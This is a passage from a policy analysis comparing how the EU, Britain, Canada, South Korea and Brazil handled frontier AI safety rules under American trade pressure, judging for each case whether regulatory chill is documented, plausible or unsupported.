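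So far, the evidence suggests that American pressure has not deterred the Commission from enforcing the Act. The Commission sent its first requests within 24 days of gaining its powers, then rejected the two companies' voluntary documents as insufficient. Before the powers took effect, Regnier said the Commission would use them to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission may still not reach a strong decision, but it could have moved much more slowly if it wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington.

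### Verdict on each decision

A verdict of "documented" requires direct evidence that American government pressure changed the decision, and none of these cases has it.

| Possible effect of American pressure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | Unsupported | No specific threat, and the bill had stalled |
| Late concessions in the code of practice | Plausible | Washington asked for changes, but companies lobbied for them too |
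| A concession on the AI Act in the 2025 trade statement | Unsupported | The statement contains none |
| Postponement of the high-risk duties | Plausible as a minor cause | Late standards and European demands explain most of it |
| Weaker frontier safety duties in the simplification package | Unsupported | The duties stayed the same |
| Slower or softer enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic | Unsupported so far | The Commission has kept escalating its inquiries |

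## Britain, Canada, South Korea and Brazil compared

Britain, Canada, South Korea and Brazil each have to negotiate with the United States on their own, while the EU negotiates trade for 27 countries and finished its AI Act before Donald Trump returned to the White House. When Trump took office in January 2025, South Korea had just passed an AI law and Brazil's Senate had approved a bill. Canada's bill had lapsed two weeks earlier, and Britain had promised one but not published it.

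These countries' exposure to American tariffs varies widely. In 2024 the United States bought about 76% of Canada's goods exports, 19% of South Korea's, 16% of Britain's and 12% of Brazil's. Britain sells the United States more services than goods, and tariffs don't apply to services.

### Britain's unpublished bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which lists planned laws, to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported that day in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The planned bill would have made companies give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Observers expected the bill before Christmas, but it didn't appear.

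In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers had delayed Britain's AI safety bill until at least the summer to stay close to the Trump administration. Other outlets retold the story but described the motive differently. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described an attempt to please Washington, and Computing wrote of fears of an American backlash. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* stressed concern that regulation would discourage investment, particularly by American companies. These accounts don't confirm one another because they all rely on the Guardian's sources. The motive matters because delaying a law for fear of a backlash is regulatory chill, while delaying it to attract investment is ordinary economic policy unless somebody has threatened to withhold the money.

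There is no public record of an American threat against the bill itself. Ministers certainly knew Washington's general view, since Vice-President Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation in Paris two weeks before the report. The timing is only suggestive, because the bill had already missed its first expected date between Trump's election and his inauguration. Still, the anonymous accounts of ministers' motives are some evidence, so American pressure is a plausible cause of the first delay.

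US pressure explains Britain's later delays less well. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced the narrow testing bill with plans for a broader one that would also cover copyright, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. The government was then fighting the House of Lords over a proposal to let AI companies use creative work unless its owners opted out. By late May the Lords had overturned the proposal three times, according to a commentary from an Australian university (UTS, 2025). A bill that had to resolve the copyright dispute as well as set rules for model testing would have taken longer under any US president.

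IAPP (2026) reported that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had instead put AI measures into laws for particular sectors. One of these would let companies test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions. This fits what the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described, that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth while reducing some national security risks.

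The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another domestic reason at Labour's 2026 conference. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and its copyright law already makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work can expect civil claims from the copyright owners, but has probably not committed a crime.

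A bigger gap in Narayan's argument is that a testing duty could also cover models trained in America and used in Britain. The minister's stated reason is therefore weak, so there may be an unstated one, although ministers give weak reasons for many kinds of decisions. In a letter to a Commons committee that September, Narayan (2026) had said that every kind of intervention remained under consideration.

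### Access to American models

The clearest statement from a named source about American influence on Britain concerns access to models, not tariffs. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a cabinet minister under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, discussed why Britain had not joined an initiative for global AI rules led by Norway and Finland. He said that the AI Security Institute had special access to American models, and that this was "partly why" the government would want to stay in step with the United States, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Jones thought Britain should join the initiative, so he evidently didn't expect the institute to lose its access as a result.

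The institute's access to new models depends on developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or learn about incidents. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

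A testing law would secure the access ministers fear losing, but proposing one might lead developers or the US government to withdraw that access first. The risk is greatest after a law is announced and before it takes effect, so a government in this position has a reason to legislate quickly or not at all.

### The dispute over Grok

Britain has also regulated an American AI product despite an open threat. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were creating sexual images of real women and children and posting them on his social network X. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. Starmer said all options were open, which people took to include a ban.

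Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, replied that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna threatened sanctions. X restricted the feature within days, but Ofcom kept its investigation open, and ministers went ahead with a law against creating such images. The American threats didn't stop the government from acting, although X's restrictions meant ministers didn't have to decide whether to ban the platform.

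Grok's images were already hurting identifiable people, and hardly anyone in British politics wanted to defend them. A duty to test models for harms that haven't happened yet would have less public support. The dispute was also about online content, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a British testing law.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has taken the question to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs about a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international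 principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government has no timetable for a bill.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles.

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
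- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presented the Compact as a way to keep AI under control and didn't mention tariffs, but it could also reduce the risk of retaliation. In the earlier testing example, a rule worth 400 faced a 20% chance of tariffs costing 5,000, so the expected cost was 1,000 and the government gave up the rule. If ten countries adopted the same rule on the same day, the United States might punish only two of them, because tariffs also hurt American importers. If it chose the two at random, each country's chance of tariffs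 would fall to 0.2 × 2/10 = 4%. The expected cost would then be 200, less than the rule is worth, so all ten should adopt it.

The protection disappears if the United States punishes every member, because each country's chance of being punished returns to 20%. Britain, as the organiser, is also less protected. If Washington always made an example of it, Britain would still face an expected cost of 1,000 while the other nine faced little. Members could correct this by sharing the loss. Tariffs costing 5,000 would then cost each of the ten countries 500, and Britain's expected cost would fall to 100. They might share the loss through joint countermeasures or easier access to one another's markets. The Compact's published principles include neither measure, nor a common start date, so for now members would share less of the cost of defending a rule than of the responsibility for it.

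American opposition is a more immediate problem. In September, Trump told the United Nations that his government would reject any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Hits Radio. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government had already planned to ask G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had urged countries in June to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. None of these statements included a penalty for countries that pass AI safety laws.

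The G20 can't compel anyone and works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or reduce it to vague language. But American support for even a fairly weak text would make it harder for Washington to call a matching British requirement an unfair trade practice. Burnham seems to be seeking that support. He told MPs that people in the AI companies were also worried about the lack of "guardrails", a word he credited to Trump.

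A coalition without the United States would share the risk more reliably. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, support the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, and Burnham has said the G20 plan would bring in such efforts. Others might join, since *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" sets him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

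Seeking international agreement first could be a respectable way for Britain to avoid a fight with Washington, but it also makes sense independently, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and a single medium-sized country has limited power over them. The government still has some leverage. Hits Radio reported in September that officials had threatened developers with legislation if they weren't open about new models. If the G20 summit fails and Britain still publishes no bill, regulatory chill will become a more convincing explanation. Until then, it is hard to tell whether the government is afraid or sincerely waiting for partners.

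### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that also covered privacy. The original text applied to "high-impact" systems, most of which were not frontier models. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments for general-purpose systems. Developers would have had to assess and reduce the harm a system could do and test whether the safeguards worked. These duties didn't depend on computing power, so they would have applied to many models besides frontier ones.

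Canada's AI bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and almost all unfinished government bills, whatever their subject. Trade pressure contributed to Trudeau's fall, since his finance minister had resigned in December partly over how to prepare for Trump's tariffs. But his government did not give up the AI bill for fear of retaliation.

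By then the bill had spent more than a year in committee. Campaigners complained that the government had consulted too little and left the main definitions to later regulations. Amazon and Microsoft told MPs that the text was too vague. Many critics also wanted to separate the AI rules from the privacy reform.

It is harder to tell whether trade pressure explains why the government didn't revive the bill. Mark Carney won the April 2025 election largely on how he would deal with Trump, and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June, Solomon said Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation and would not simply bring the old bill back. He also pointed out that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, but he didn't mention any punishment for regulating. This suggests he worried that regulating alone would leave Canadian companies behind.

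Less than three weeks later, Canada dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks, so ministers knew that a technology dispute could disrupt trade negotiations. However, no American threat against the AI bill is publicly known, and Solomon had announced the new approach before Canada withdrew the tax. The tax dispute may have made ministers even less willing to try again. That would be anticipatory chill, but nobody has published the minutes or interviews needed to show it.

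Canada has since been willing to disagree publicly with Washington about AI. It supported the Norwegian and Finnish initiative and, according to Stan, signalled before a G20 meeting in September 2026 that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Backing an initiative is a much smaller commitment than passing a law, but a government very afraid of American retaliation might have avoided even that.

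### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

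Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be subject to the EU's safety duties but not Korea's. When the law took effect, Korean officials acknowledged that no existing model met all the criteria for the frontier duties.

The high threshold in Korea's decree also appears in California's SB 53 and in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. Korea may have copied an American standard, as Canada's regulators often do, but the threshold could also have been a deliberate concession to American developers. It would be hard to tell which without early drafts of the decree.

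The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. This is weak evidence that trade pressure held back enforcement, even though Korea was negotiating with Washington over tariffs and digital rules while officials were preparing the decree. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $22,000, and a developer that breached the safety duties would normally face it only after ignoring an order from the ministry. OpenAI or Google would have little reason to seek Washington's help to avoid a fine of that size.

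Korean start-ups had much more reason to want the delay. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a local industry group, 98% of the AI start-ups questioned had no system for complying with the act. Many would have to label AI-generated content or check whether their products counted as high-impact, even though they would never train a frontier model. The grace period covered the whole act, and these start-ups gained the most from it.

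Most American complaints about Korean digital rules have not been about frontier AI. When Greer asked Korea for "outcomes", Washington was concerned about the regulation of platforms such as those run by Google, X and Meta, according to The Korea Times. No American threat over the AI Basic Act's frontier duties is publicly known. Korea kept the act on schedule during the tariff talks, even as its lawmakers set aside a bill on platform monopolies.

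*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers another explanation for such caution. It describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have ties to both the United States and China and can gain influence by working with each. Their governments may deliberately delay commitments, because committing too early could tie them to technology or rules that later lose out.

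Korea's lenient first year fits this theory, but the theory covers more than one motive. A government might delay to manage uncertainty about which rules will become standard, or because it could lose American chips, which would be regulatory chill. Korea's grace period would look the same in either case, and the survey of start-ups supports a simpler explanation than both.

### Brazil's bill under investigation

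Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk would have to test them, document the results and reduce foreseeable harm. Before Trump took office, senators had weakened the bill by removing social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, as the opposition and technology companies had demanded.

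A committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was studying the AI bill in July 2025, when the United States opened the Section 301 case that led to its 25% tariff. AI safety is not among the grounds Covington lists, but a broad complaint about digital trade could have worried legislators who were about to regulate American AI companies.

The committee continued its hearings after the case opened but did not finish in 2025 as planned. That December, President Lula's government sent Congress a second bill to set up the national system that would supervise AI, because of doubts about whether senators could constitutionally create one themselves. This suggests the government was not trying to quietly drop the AI rules, since it could have left that legal problem unsolved.

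The Chamber had other reasons to move slowly. AI companies strongly opposed a requirement in the Senate's text that they pay for copyrighted work used in training, and Brazilian industry groups wanted lighter rules. Elections were also due in October 2026. These reasons don't rule out American influence on individual legislators, but no public evidence links the delay to the tariff case.

Brazil's trade position also helps explain why it could continue with its AI bill. China buys more than twice as much from Brazil as the United States does. Once the tariff was in force, there was also no obvious reason to expect that dropping the bill would get it removed. American negotiators could later demand that Brazil drop the bill, particularly if they offered to reduce the tariff in return.

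### What four cases can show

| Country | Share of goods exports to US, 2024 | Frontier duties | Public US threat against them | Result | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16% | Submit models for testing (planned) | None | Bill never published | Copyright dispute, focus on growth |
| Canada | 76% | Assess, reduce and test risks of general-purpose systems | None | Lapsed in January 2025, not revived | Prorogation, criticism of the bill, fear of regulating alone |
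| South Korea | 19% | Manage and report risks above 10^26 operations | None | In force since January 2026, no fines for at least a year | Unprepared start-ups |
| Brazil | 12% | Test models, document results and reduce systemic risks | None, but a tariff case over other digital rules | Passed by the Senate, still in the Chamber at the end of 2025 | Copyright, industry lobbying, elections |

By the standard used for the EU's decisions, American pressure is a plausible cause of Britain's first delay and perhaps a minor cause of Canada's failure to revive its bill. The evidence does not support the claim that it weakened Korea's law or slowed Brazil's bill. Canada, the most exposed of the four, has no law, which fits the idea of regulatory chill, but Korea is slightly more exposed than Britain and has a law. With only four countries, one surprising election could reverse the pattern.

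Timing may matter as much as exposure. Korea's parliament passed its AI law before Trump took office, so later governments only had to decide how to apply it. Britain would have had to publish a new bill during trade negotiations. Governments threatened over digital taxes and platform rules also gave up proposals more readily than laws already in force.

A more serious problem is that all four governments promised or proposed a rule, so the comparison leaves out any that were deterred earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 governments would like to regulate frontier models. Fear of tariffs stops eight before they tell anyone and leads two of the other 12 to drop their bills. A researcher who studied only the 12 public proposals would conclude that fear stopped one government in six, when it had stopped half of the 20.

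Australia shows how hard it is to study cases nearer the start of the process. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including some general-purpose models. In May 2025 the legal researcher Michael Davis predicted in the UTS commentary that Australia would consider Trump's likely response when making any further decision. That December the government set the guardrails aside and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The outcome fits Davis's prediction, but Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had also urged it to pause the plan.

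Australia published a proposal that researchers could later compare with the result. Other governments may have discussed a testing duty only in private, and researchers would need interviews or internal legislative plans to find those cases. Britain's bill was nearly as hard to find, since no draft ever appeared. Few people would have asked why there was no bill if the King's Speech had not made that one promise.
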